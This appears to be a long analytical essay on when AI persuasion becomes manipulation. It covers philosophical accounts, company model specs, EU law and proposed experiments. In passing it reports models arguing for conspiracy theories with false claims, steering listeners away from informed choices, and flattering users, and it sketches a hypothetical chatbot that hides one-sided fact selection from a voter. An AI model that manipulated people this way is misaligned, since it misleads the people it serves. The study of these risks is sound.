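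Every answer has to leave something out, but that doesn't justify a chatbot choosing facts to win an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar excuse for nudges, which are small changes in how choices appear that steer people towards a particular option. The excuse is that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so it isn't manipulative to put the salad there. The entry responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people. He uses the crowd as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, and the shove isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

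How could anyone tell whether a selection is fair? Stray proposes asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides share equally. Suppose a survey produced these results for three answers about the water measure:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
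| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 30% |

Someone applying Stray's rule would choose B. Researchers can apply the rule without first deciding who is right, which is a practical advantage. In a bitter dispute, though, even the best answer might satisfy only a fifth of each side, because partisans tend to see balanced reports as biased against them.

An answer can also be fair to both groups without being accurate. Giving two facts for each side might please supporters and opponents equally, but it would understate the case for the pipes. Stray expects accurate answers to do well because people who care about accuracy will object if an answer leaves out important evidence. That would help here only if supporters noticed that their side had more facts and complained.

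### Getting around someone's judgement

Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would be a clear example, because a person would buy a drink due to a message she never consciously saw and so could not have weighed. Rational persuasion, by contrast, works only if the person weighs the message.

Manipulation is hard to define. If it has to bypass reasoning completely, then guilt trips and flattery don't count, and neither does anything in a text conversation where people read and reply to every argument. If any influence that isn't strictly rational counts, then so does dressing up for a job interview. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs that told people nothing new would also count, although it may only help them take the danger seriously.

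Moti Gorin offers a more useful version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and that it can do this without bypassing anyone's rationality. One way to apply this idea is to ask what the speaker would have done if the facts had been different. An honest adviser who learns that the pipes are nearly new will stop recommending new ones, while a chatbot instructed to win yes votes will look for other arguments.

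In many experiments on AI persuasion, researchers chose the model's side at random, regardless of the merits of the issue. By this strict test, even the model's accurate and relevant arguments were part of a process that didn't track reasons. But the test may be too strict. School debaters also argue for whichever side they draw, and few people think a debate manipulates its audience. As with the defence lawyer, it probably matters that the audience knows how the speaker came to take that side.

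Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025) focuses on the listener instead. He defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. Giving in against one's better judgement also counts as a mistake, which is how Noggle explains pressure and nagging. On his account, tricking people and wearing them down both work by inducing mistakes.

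Selection neglect is a mistake, so the account is plausible for one-sided facts. The same six facts might manipulate a voter who takes them for the whole story, but not her neighbour who realises a campaign chose them. The account is weaker on pressure, because some people who give in to it may not be making a mistake. A parent who buys a phone to end weeks of nagging may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the money.

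Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Noggle (1996) judged this by the influencer's own standards, so someone who sincerely passes on a bad argument isn't manipulating anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant of those that focus on the influencer. Other philosophers ask whether the listener's belief or reason is objectively faulty. The objective standard is easier to apply to AI because researchers can check whether a conversation leads people into errors, but cannot easily establish what a language model sincerely believes.

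### Hidden aims

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Other philosophers require only that the manipulator hide his intentions. The best argument for both definitions is that people can defend themselves against influence they know about. If the voter knows that a chatbot is picking facts to win her vote, she can ask what it left out or give its six facts less weight.

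In the experiments by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Orchinik and Rand, chatbots had less influence on people who had seen the chatbot's instructions or a general warning. These experiments also show that the hidden part of AI persuasion can simply be the rule a chatbot uses to choose what to write, even when people can read every word it writes.

Some manipulation is open, though. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes his aim clear, as does a group that pressures a friend into smoking. And some hidden aims are harmless. A doctor may privately hope that her patient will choose surgery, yet describe both options so fairly that he would gain nothing useful from knowing her preference.

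Disclosing an AI's bias doesn't always protect people either. In the auto-complete experiments, telling writers about the bias didn't change how much the AI influenced them. So a company that publishes its chatbot's aims hasn't necessarily made the chatbot harmless.

### Ending up less informed

We could ignore the speaker and ask only whether a conversation moved the voter closer to her informed opinion. This approach fits the democratic ideal that Argyle describes, in which people change their minds in response to better arguments. It also covers unintended mistakes, and it measures what the voter presumably wants from the conversation. But it is hard in practice to work out what her informed opinion would be, which deliberative polls try to estimate.

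But a good result doesn't make the method acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a man who manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He helps her do what she had chosen, and he may be justified, but helping her without manipulation would have been better. The case of the patients Gorgias talked into surgery is similar if he used tricks.

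Honest people can also leave others worse off. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who follows good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The result is harmful, but nobody manipulated anyone. So this test can find failures of informing, but it can't show whether a speaker crossed either boundary.

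### Sorting persuasion by how it works

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, use "persuasion" for both legitimate and manipulative influence, and distinguish the two by how they work. They call an AI's output rational persuasion if it is likely to influence people by giving them "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". They call it manipulative if it is likely to influence people by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics [mental shortcuts] or misrepresenting information", in ways likely to weaken their decision-making. Neither definition requires the AI to have intentions, because both depend on what the output is likely to do.

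They also distinguish harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. In their view, the process of manipulation always does some harm because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. Rational persuasion avoids this harm, though its outcome may still be bad. They focus on process partly because outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories might help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. But a developer can look for threats or fake expertise in a model's output without knowing anything about the user.

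The researchers then rank six mechanisms by how likely they are to harm people's decision-making:

| Risk | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency; manipulative strategies such as threats and fearmongering |
| Intermediate | Seeming human; building trust and rapport; altering how choices appear |
| Lower | Personalisation |

Selective use of facts does not fit neatly into this scheme. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways to alter how choices appear, which puts it at intermediate risk. But if the chosen facts are true and relevant, presenting them counts as rational persuasion by the researchers' definition, and if it exploits selection neglect, it counts as manipulation. A message can be both, and which definition fits better depends on whether the listener realises that someone has selected the facts.

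El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since one speaker can do both at once. Their example is a fitness coach who cites real health benefits while also shaming a client about his body. A checker could mark the shaming separately, but a tool that looks for manipulative sentences would find nothing in a cherry-picked briefing, because no single sentence is at fault.

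They also say that arguments in a language or jargon that the listener can't follow don't count as rational persuasion. This implies that an AI that persuades with large numbers of facts may be using rational persuasion only in form if people can't weigh all the facts in one long message before the next arrives.

### Is persuasion by evidence welcome?

Stafford thinks we should be glad that AI persuades with evidence. If people responded mainly to flattery or secret verbal tricks, a skilled model could persuade them of anything. Since they respond to evidence and argument, AI has to influence them the same way everyone else does. The facts also limit what a speaker who relies on them can claim, which favors whoever has the better case.

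Stafford compares the worry about AI with a worry about books. Books can persuade people, and authors have been able to fill them with lies for thousands of years, but readers haven't become helpless. They trust some books more than others, and they hear opposing views. Stafford expects the same to happen with AI, since a model that nobody trusts can't persuade anyone. He also considers a more pessimistic outcome, in which each side races to find or invent facts until facts lose their value, but he thinks some corruption is very different from complete corruption.

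One reply is that people can't check an AI's claims while they are talking to it. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation. At two minutes each, checking them all would take over an hour. Few people would bother, and participants in those experiments were poor at noticing when a partner had made things up. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that people will trust a misleading model less only if they find out that it misled them.

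The comparison with books is weaker here too. Every reader of a book sees the same text, so one critic can find its errors for everybody. A chatbot writes a new text for each person, usually in private, so a critic may never see it.

AI might also help people check what they've been told. Stafford's newsletter recommends using it to supply context that readers wouldn't have thought to ask for. The voter could give her six facts to another chatbot and ask what was missing, which might turn up the $15 million that the district never spent. This seems promising for people who already suspect they have heard only one side, but someone who found the first conversation clear and helpful has little reason to start a second.

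Stafford has a good answer to anyone who thinks persuasion is bad in itself. But his argument does less to show that a particular conversation was fair, because his safeguards work over months or years and the voter may have only a few days before the ballot.

### The rules for AI companies

OpenAI initially tried to limit its models to informing people. The first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, this default has the problem Stray describes, because good information sometimes ought to change people's minds. OpenAI later adopted the principle "Seek the truth together", which allows for that.

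The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 2026, reorganises the company's guidance around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two bear directly on persuasion. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and does, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

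The new Spec also contains something close to the test of informed opinion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage asking the model to consider what a user might want after learning about "overlooked consequences" or taking more time to think. But the model must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as "a decision the user has already made". So it may give the voter information that could change her mind, but it shouldn't steer her towards the opinion it expects her to reach. The Spec warns that such steering would risk paternalism, which is also Tsai's concern.

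OpenAI has a firmer commitment against large-scale manipulation. In an earlier version of the Spec, reposted on CSDN, the company promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz reports that the October update left these red-line principles unchanged.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". Claude may try to change people's beliefs with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as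 dishonest, because both Claude and the user know that the essay is meant to persuade.

Models don't always behave as these documents require. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models followed written rules, mainly by having a company's own model judge the answers. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against OpenAI's rules, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. That model is now old, but newer ones have similar lapses. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for conspiracy theories, it nearly always complied, and many of its claims were false.

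European law sets a much higher bar. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the EU AI Act that would ban "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. The final Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, keeps that wording, but the ban covers an AI system only if several further conditions hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
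- It causes someone to take a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, explain that the ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion. They describe such persuasion as open about its aims and respectful of people's ability to choose for themselves, and manipulation as usually covert. The guidelines distinguish persuasion from manipulation much as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do, but the law adds a requirement of serious harm.

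That requirement probably excludes most of the influence that researchers have measured, because a ten-point shift on a survey scale is not a decision. Even if a chatbot's one-sided facts changed how the voter voted on new pipes, it would be hard to show that the change caused significant harm. So a company could break Anthropic's or OpenAI's standards for honest influence without doing anything that Article 5 forbids.

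### Four conversations about the same pipes

Suppose that the voter starts with even odds on whether the pipes will pay for themselves, and that the ten relevant facts together support 69%. She could have any of these conversations, in which every statement is true:

- **Balanced briefing:** The chatbot gives her all ten facts.
- **Open advocate:** The chatbot gives her the six favourable facts, and tells her that it is arguing for a yes vote and has left out the other side.
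- **Hidden advocate:** The chatbot gives her the same six facts without mentioning its aim.
- **Accidental tilt:** She asks a neutral question, and nobody has told the chatbot to take a side. It has room for four facts and a habit of mentioning drawbacks first, so it gives her the four unfavourable ones.

| Test | Balanced briefing | Open advocate | Hidden advocate | Accidental tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
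| Does anyone intend to change her view? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the chatbot say anything false? | No | No | No | No |
| Does she hear only one side? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it exploit a weakness in her judgement? | No | Not if she allows for the selection | Yes, selection neglect | She makes the same mistake, but nobody exploits it |
| Does it conceal an aim? | No | No | Yes | It has no aim to conceal |
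| Does she end up further from 69% than she began? | No, she reaches 69% | Not if she allows for the selection | Yes, she reaches 92% | Yes, she falls to 16% |

The balanced briefing passes all the tests. The other three conversations also pass the check for false statements, so that check can't distinguish them from the briefing. A company that promised only accuracy could offer any of the four.

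The open advocate is clearly persuading the voter, but on most of these accounts it isn't manipulating her. That verdict depends partly on how she treats the disclosure. If she ignores it, she ends up at 92%, as she would with the hidden advocate. If she takes it seriously, she still has to guess how strong the missing facts are. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a chatbot's instructions, about half of its effect remained, so real listeners probably fall between these extremes.

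Five of the six tests count against the hidden advocate, and it is the only one of the four that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would clearly call manipulative. It also fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. But it gives the same six facts in the same words as the open advocate, so a moderator who saw only those facts couldn't tell the two apart. She would need to know the chatbot's instructions and what the voter knew about them.

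The tests' results differ most for the accidental tilt. It leaves the voter 53 points from the view the evidence supports, compared with 23 points for the hidden advocate, even though it involves no intent, lies or concealment and many people would call it an ordinary answer. The example is deliberately extreme, but a milder habit of the same kind could also mislead her. Klenk might call the company negligent if it had never checked for such habits. Under an account that requires intent, the tilt would not be manipulation, although the voter has been badly informed and may vote against pipes she would have supported if she had heard all ten facts.

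## Which experiments would separate informing from persuading?

Most persuasion experiments could not distinguish between the voter's four conversations about the pipes, because a change in her rating doesn't show what caused it. The AI might have told her what she needed to know (informing) or only the facts that suited its side (selection), or she might have responded to its tone, its confidence or the number of claims it made (style). These three explanations predict the same result in a simple before-and-after test, but different results in better designed experiments.

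### Opposed speakers and a balanced briefing

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to an AI that argues for the water measure, an AI that argues against it, or a briefing that covers all the relevant facts. If the two AIs inform people, both should move opinions closer to those of people given the briefing. If the AIs instead persuade by selecting facts or through style, each should move opinions toward the side it argues for.

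Two simple quantities summarise the result:

common shift = (change when the AI argues for + change when it argues against) ÷ 2

directional shift = (change when the AI argues for − change when it argues against) ÷ 2

The common shift is the change in belief that both speakers produce, and the directional shift is the change that depends on which side the speaker argues. The table shows both shifts for the experiments in which Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories. We calculated the shifts from their published averages.

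| Experiment | Argued for | Argued against | Common shift | Directional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | +0.75 | 12.85 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | −0.5 | 12.4 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, truth constraint | +4.55 | −10.98 | −3.2 | 7.8 |

When the AI could invent evidence, almost all the movement was towards whichever side it argued. When it had to be truthful, that effect was smaller, and the two groups together moved about 3 points towards disbelief. Since nearly all the theories were false, this overall move towards disbelief looks like a sign of informing.

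But a common shift can have other causes. The constrained model sometimes argued against theories it was supposed to defend. Costello and colleagues also compared only the conversations in which the model would have argued for the theory if asked. In those, arguing for the theory had an effect 3.09 points smaller than arguing against it, which implies a common shift of only about −1.5. GPT-5.2 is a more extreme case, because it mostly argued against the theory whichever side the researchers gave it. Its listeners ended up closer to the truth, but a model biased towards something false would also produce a common shift.

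The model may also argue one side better than the other. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 British adults rated feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o. Compared with people who only recorded their own views, those who heard the model argue that feminism had not gone far enough moved by −0.96, and those who heard it argue that feminism had gone too far moved by +0.38. That gives a common shift of −0.29 and a directional shift of 0.67. When the model had no assigned side, people moved by −0.37, so the common shift roughly matches the model's own lean.

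The model also responded to the stated reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 24% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. Frantzi and colleagues suspect a bias from training, though they note that there may be fewer good arguments for the second position. The common shift alone can't distinguish these explanations.

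Drift is another problem. If everyone's ratings fall a little the second time, the common shift includes all of that fall, while the directional shift doesn't because the drift cancels out. Costello and colleagues had no control group, so a real common shift of a point or two would be hard to tell apart from drift.

The common shift also doesn't measure what full information would do, even when every fact is true. In the earlier example, the six favourable facts took the voter from 50% to 92%, the four unfavourable ones took her from 50% to 16%, and all ten took her to 69%. The common shift is the average of a 42-point rise and a 34-point fall, or about 4 points, but hearing everything moved her 19 points. The figures differ partly because averaging the two conversations gives each set of facts half the weight it has when she hears all ten, and partly because probabilities have less room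 to move near the ends of the scale.

That is why the experiment needs the briefing. At least one of the two groups in the psychedelics experiment must have moved away from its informed opinion, and a briefing would have suggested which one and how far.

The briefing should be a conversation of the same length as the others, or the effect of its balance can't be separated from the effect of its format. An ordinary chatbot without instructions would be a poor substitute, because Poungpeth and colleagues found persuasive techniques in virtually all conversations with such chatbots, and Frantzi and colleagues' model moved opinion without having a side to argue.

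### Inform people first, then let the AI argue

Experiments with opposed speakers can't distinguish selection from style, since both make opinion follow the AI's side, but a method from advertising research can. In *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (2001), Ackerberg studied individual consumers' purchases of a new brand of yogurt. He reasoned that informative adverts should mainly affect people who have never tried the yogurt, because everyone else already knows what it is like, while adverts that give the brand prestige should affect both groups. The adverts mainly affected people who hadn't tried the yogurt, so Ackerberg concluded that their main effect was to inform.

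For AI persuasion, a thorough briefing can take the place of tasting the yogurt. Researchers would give a random half of the participants all the relevant facts, then have the AI argue one side with everyone. If the AI works by supplying facts, it should have little effect on people who already know them. This is true even if it selects its facts, because briefed people also know the ones it leaves out. If it works through style, it should still move them. A rough measure is

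share of the effect due to new facts = 1 − (effect on briefed people ÷ effect on unbriefed people)

If the AI moves unbriefed people 10 points and briefed people 2 points, the share is 80%.

In Ackerberg's data, people chose for themselves whether to try a yogurt, so those who tried it may differ from those who didn't. Choosing at random which participants to brief avoids this problem. Comparing participants who happen to know more about politics with those who know less doesn't avoid it.

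However, a briefing also makes opinions firmer. Someone who has just studied an issue may resist flattery and repetition as well as facts, and the formula would then overstate how much of the effect comes from facts. To check, researchers could brief one group only on the facts the AI will use, and another only on the facts against its side. If new facts matter, the AI should have much less effect on the first group. If firmer opinions explain the resistance, both groups should resist about equally. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because people who know the opposing facts have replies ready, and people who know the AI's facts may already have moved towards its side and have less room to move further.

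Information can also put people off, which praise isn't meant to do. In *Advertising, the matchmaker*, Anand and Shachar (2011) studied adverts for television shows and separated the information in an advert from its direct effect on how much people like the show. They point out that an informative advert can make someone less likely to choose what it promotes. A viewer who can't stand hospital dramas may learn from a trailer that a new show is set in a hospital, and skip it.

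The same should happen with an AI that informs people. Suppose an AI argues for a yes vote by telling a voter that a state grant will cover a quarter of the cost of the pipes. If she wants the state to spend less, the grant is a reason to vote no. Researchers could ask about such values beforehand and predict who should move towards no. If those people moved towards yes as readily as everyone else, they probably weren't responding to the content of the fact. This test needs a fixed set of facts, because an AI that tailors its case would avoid mentioning the grant to her.

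### Keep the facts and change the delivery

Researchers can test style directly by giving the AI a fixed set of, say, ten facts about the pipes and requiring it to use all of them and no others. They would then vary one thing at a time, such as whether the AI is told to inform the voter or to win her vote, whether the costs come before or after the benefits, and whether the wording is plain or vivid. If only the facts matter, none of these changes should make a difference.

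Existing experiments rarely keep the facts fixed. When Chen and colleagues changed the prompt, the models changed both what they said and how they said it, and slowing the AI to human speed reduced the number of words as well as the number of facts. Giving a model a side can change its use of evidence even if it isn't told to persuade. Frantzi and colleagues' model introduced new evidence in 73% of conversations when it had no side, 88% when it argued that feminism had gone too far, and 98% when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough.

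If two versions of the same facts had different effects on opinion, that wouldn't prove manipulation. Saying that bills will rise by "only" $4 tells the voter that the speaker considers $4 a small amount, and she may reasonably take that into account. An AI trying to win her vote may also explain why the leaks matter, and that explanation is part of the argument. To investigate further, researchers could show everyone the other version afterwards. People who have read both have the same facts and explanations, so their opinions should converge. If those who read the vivid version first remain more favourable, something other than content is affecting their opinions.

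With a fixed file, researchers could also test whether people respond to the number of claims or to their content. They could replace half of the relevant facts with true but irrelevant ones of the same length, such as the year the pipe manufacturer was founded. The AI should stay about as persuasive if people treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and become much less persuasive if they respond to content. Too many pointless facts could make the AI seem incompetent, though, so the irrelevant facts would have to seem plausibly relevant.

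The AI won't always keep to the file. The main comparison should still include every conversation, because the AI may depart from the file more often when its assigned side is hard to defend, and discarding those conversations would then leave groups that are no longer alike. A second analysis should include only the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions.

### Do attitudes follow beliefs?

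Most AI persuasion experiments measure attitudes and leave out the beliefs that are supposed to change them. Economists have well-developed methods for measuring both, which Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, review. The usual procedure is to ask for a specific belief, give a random group the true figure, and ask again. Researchers can then estimate

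change in belief = *a* + *r* × (told × gap) + *b* × told + *c* × gap + error

where "told" is 1 for people who received the figure and 0 for everyone else, and the gap is the true figure minus the person's first answer. The number *r* is the learning rate, or how much more of the gap people close because they received the information.

The voter who expects her bill to rise by $15, when the true figure is $4, has a gap of −$11. If people like her close 70% of the gap after learning the figure, and 10% when researchers simply ask them twice, the learning rate is the difference, 0.6. People close some of the gap without the figure because they think harder the second time or correct a typing mistake. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, people who saw a professional forecast of the chance of a recession had a learning rate of 0.32, which fell to 0.13 two weeks later.

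Measuring voters' beliefs first allows a demanding test of whether information is what persuades them. Suppose an AI arguing for a yes vote tells two voters that a measure would cost each of them $4. If the information persuades them, the voter who expected to pay $15 should like the measure more, and the one who expected to pay $2 should like it less. If the AI's style persuades them, both should move towards yes.

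If people whose beliefs changed also changed their attitudes, the new beliefs may not be the cause. Someone who has come to like the measure may lower her guess about its cost to match. Researchers can rule this out by randomly assigning the information people receive. Haaland and colleagues recommend considering an active control group, which receives different true information instead of none. Some people might see the district's honest forecast of $4 a month, and others an independent auditor's honest forecast of $7. Both groups have then thought about the cost and received a figure, so they differ only in which forecast they saw.

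If people who saw $4 expect to pay $2 less than those who saw $7, and their support for the measure is 3 points higher, then each dollar off the expected cost raises support by about 1.5 points. If a persuasive conversation lowers people's expected cost by $8 and raises their support by 20 points, beliefs about cost would explain 12 of those points. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate, because it uses the randomly assigned forecast to isolate the effect of the belief.

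The calculation assumes that the forecast affects support only through beliefs about cost. Haaland and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails, because learning about one thing changes beliefs about others. People who received information about inflation, for example, also changed their expectations about economic growth. A low forecast might make the voter think that the district is well run, in which case 1.5 points per dollar overstates the effect of beliefs about cost. Researchers can also make the opposite error. If they measure beliefs about only three of the many claims in a persuasive conversation, they will mistake the effect of the rest for an effect of style.

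In earlier experiments, information usually changed beliefs much more than attitudes. In one that Haaland and colleagues review, information raised people's estimate of a poor child's chance of staying at the bottom of the income ladder by 9.7 percentage points, but had essentially no average effect on the policies they wanted. Sometimes attitudes change almost as much as beliefs. In another experiment, evidence that low-skilled immigration doesn't harm the labour market moved beliefs by 0.17 standard deviations and support for such immigration by 0.14. But if an AI changed attitudes a lot while beliefs hardly changed, it would be doing something that ordinary information rarely does.

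Asking about beliefs and attitudes on the same topic before and after a conversation also makes the study's purpose easy to guess, so people may give the answers they think the researchers want. One remedy is to repeat the questions weeks later in a survey that looks unrelated, with a different consent form and questions on other subjects.

### Show people the AI's instructions

Disclosing an AI's instructions could also help detect selection. People have good reason to give the AI's facts less weight if they learn that it selected them, but not if they learn that its account is balanced.

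In September 2026, Orchinik and Rand reported the two warning experiments already mentioned, with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, GPT-4.1 argued about denser housing, using either facts or emotional appeals. A general warning reduced its effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined four attitudes with a choice between two charities. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political topics. The general warning reduced its effect by 3.2 points, and a warning that also named the AI's side reduced it by 3.5. Both estimates from the second experiment are imprecise, and the 3.2-point reduction is barely consistent with zero. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%.

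After the warning, people's measured trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, and there may not have been a real drop. People seem to have become warier of the conversation they were having without becoming much warier of the technology in general. We would expect that if they were responding sensibly to selected facts. But people were also warned that AI answers aren't always accurate and that models can be made to manipulate, so they may have been guarding against falsehoods or tricks.

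Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured how people react to disclosure. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't clearly angrier. This suggests they were thinking critically, not just resisting out of annoyance. The evidence is limited because the researchers asked about these reactions after measuring attitudes. Participants had little to learn from the label that only identified the chatbot as AI, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI.

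Neither study can show whether people discounted the AI's facts by the right amount. Someone who ignores everything a persuasive AI says will throw away true and useful information, while someone who discounts too little will still end up too close to its side. Two additions would help:

- Some participants would talk with a balanced AI and see its instructions too. People who discount sensibly should still learn from it, whereas people who distrust any AI with visible instructions should not.
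- Others would learn exactly how the AI selected its facts. If the voter knows that there are ten equally strong facts and that the AI mentions only those in favour, the correct answer is 69%, and researchers can measure how close she gets.

People who have just learned that an AI wants to persuade them may also under-report how much their views changed, to avoid seeming easily led. The disguised follow-up survey would help with this too.

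### Compare AI with deliberation

Several of these designs need a standard for informed opinion. On real political issues, the best available standard may be a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and let them question experts who disagree with each other. They then survey the same citizens again. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how public opinion would change if people had the time and help to consider the issue properly.

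Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compared this kind of change with the influence of AI. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting, energy, taxes and how chatbots should behave. They then had each of 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not tell the models to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants used the AI as a discussion partner on one of the polls' topics, and the rest talked with it about travel.

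Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The correlation was statistically significant for both the American political issues and the questions about chatbots. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so it seems to come from discussing the topic. The six models influenced opinion in similar ways, although people rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than the others.

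However, the AI conversations didn't bring people closer together. In the deliberative polls on political issues, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, it was essentially unchanged (+0.03). The spread of individual opinions also fell in the deliberative polls but rose slightly with AI, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens who disagree are less likely to do.

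A correlation across proposals doesn't show how large the changes in support are, or whether the AI shifted all of them by the same amount. Suppose deliberation raises support for three proposals by 1, 2 and 3 points. An AI that raises support by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points has almost no effect, yet its effects correlate perfectly with those of deliberation. The correlation is also perfect for an AI that raises support by 5, 6 and 7 points, which is 4 points more than deliberation does on every proposal.

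In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a blog post about the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that a model might move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, such as faulty arguments or a one-sided story. They therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They don't consider a perfect correlation with the polls ideal, but a zero or negative one would worry them. The benchmark also assumes that a different random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in much the same way.

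The paper notes further limits. Experts choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and no choice is entirely free of bias. The data come only from the United States. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll does, and the benchmark would then count its better influence as a fault.

Deliberative polls could also improve the test with opposed speakers. Researchers could have AIs argue for and against each of the 65 proposals and calculate each proposal's common shift. If these shifts correlated with the opinion changes in the polls, they would be harder to dismiss as drift. A slant shared by the briefing materials and the models' training text could still produce the correlation.

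In a game, researchers know exactly what the informed choice is because they set it themselves. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), persuaders tried to get a listener to choose a particular policy proposal out of three by revealing facts about the proposals. The persuader knew all nine facts, and the listener lacked four. One proposal looked best given what the listener knew at the start, but a different one would look best to someone who knew all nine facts. The persuader's favourite looked best if the listener learned only two particular facts. A successful persuader therefore led the listener away from the informed choice, without needing to lie.

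In one version, the listener was a computer program that changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it was shown the program's information and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to ask for them. When people replaced the program as listeners, o3 outperformed human persuaders, although its lead was clear only when it was shown what the listeners knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader can succeed without reasoning about what the listener knows and wants, for instance through rhetoric, and that o3 is very good at this kind of persuasion.

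Comparing the two kinds of listener is a good way to separate the effect of the selection of facts from that of style. The program can't respond to charm or confidence, so only the facts can change its choice. It could still choose the wrong proposal because it took the facts it received at face value. The comparison with people is less clean, since they may volunteer more information than the program did or try to be helpful. The game also uses assigned values and simple pay-offs, which make the informed choice easy to define but unlike most political decisions.

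### One combined experiment

A single experiment could combine most of these tests. Researchers would compile a file of relevant facts on each of several little-known ballot measures. Supporters and opponents would add facts and challenge any they thought false or irrelevant, so that neither side alone decided what counts as full information. Participants would rate their support for each measure from 0 to 100 and answer questions about the facts, such as how much bills would rise. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant to one of eleven groups.

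| What they read first | Conversation | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | Unrelated topic | 1 |
| Unrelated article | AI presents the whole file | 1 |
| Unrelated article | AI argues for or against, using only the file | 2 |
| Unrelated article | The same, with the AI's instructions shown | 2 |
| Unrelated article | AI argues for or against, with no limit on its claims | 2 |
| The whole file | Unrelated topic | 1 |
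| The whole file | AI argues for or against, using only the file | 2 |

Afterwards, everyone would answer the questions about facts and rate the measure again, and could sign a real petition for or against it. Those who hadn't seen the whole file would then read it and give a third rating. A month later, a seemingly unrelated survey would repeat the questions. The researchers would also check every claim the AIs made and correct any false ones before people left.

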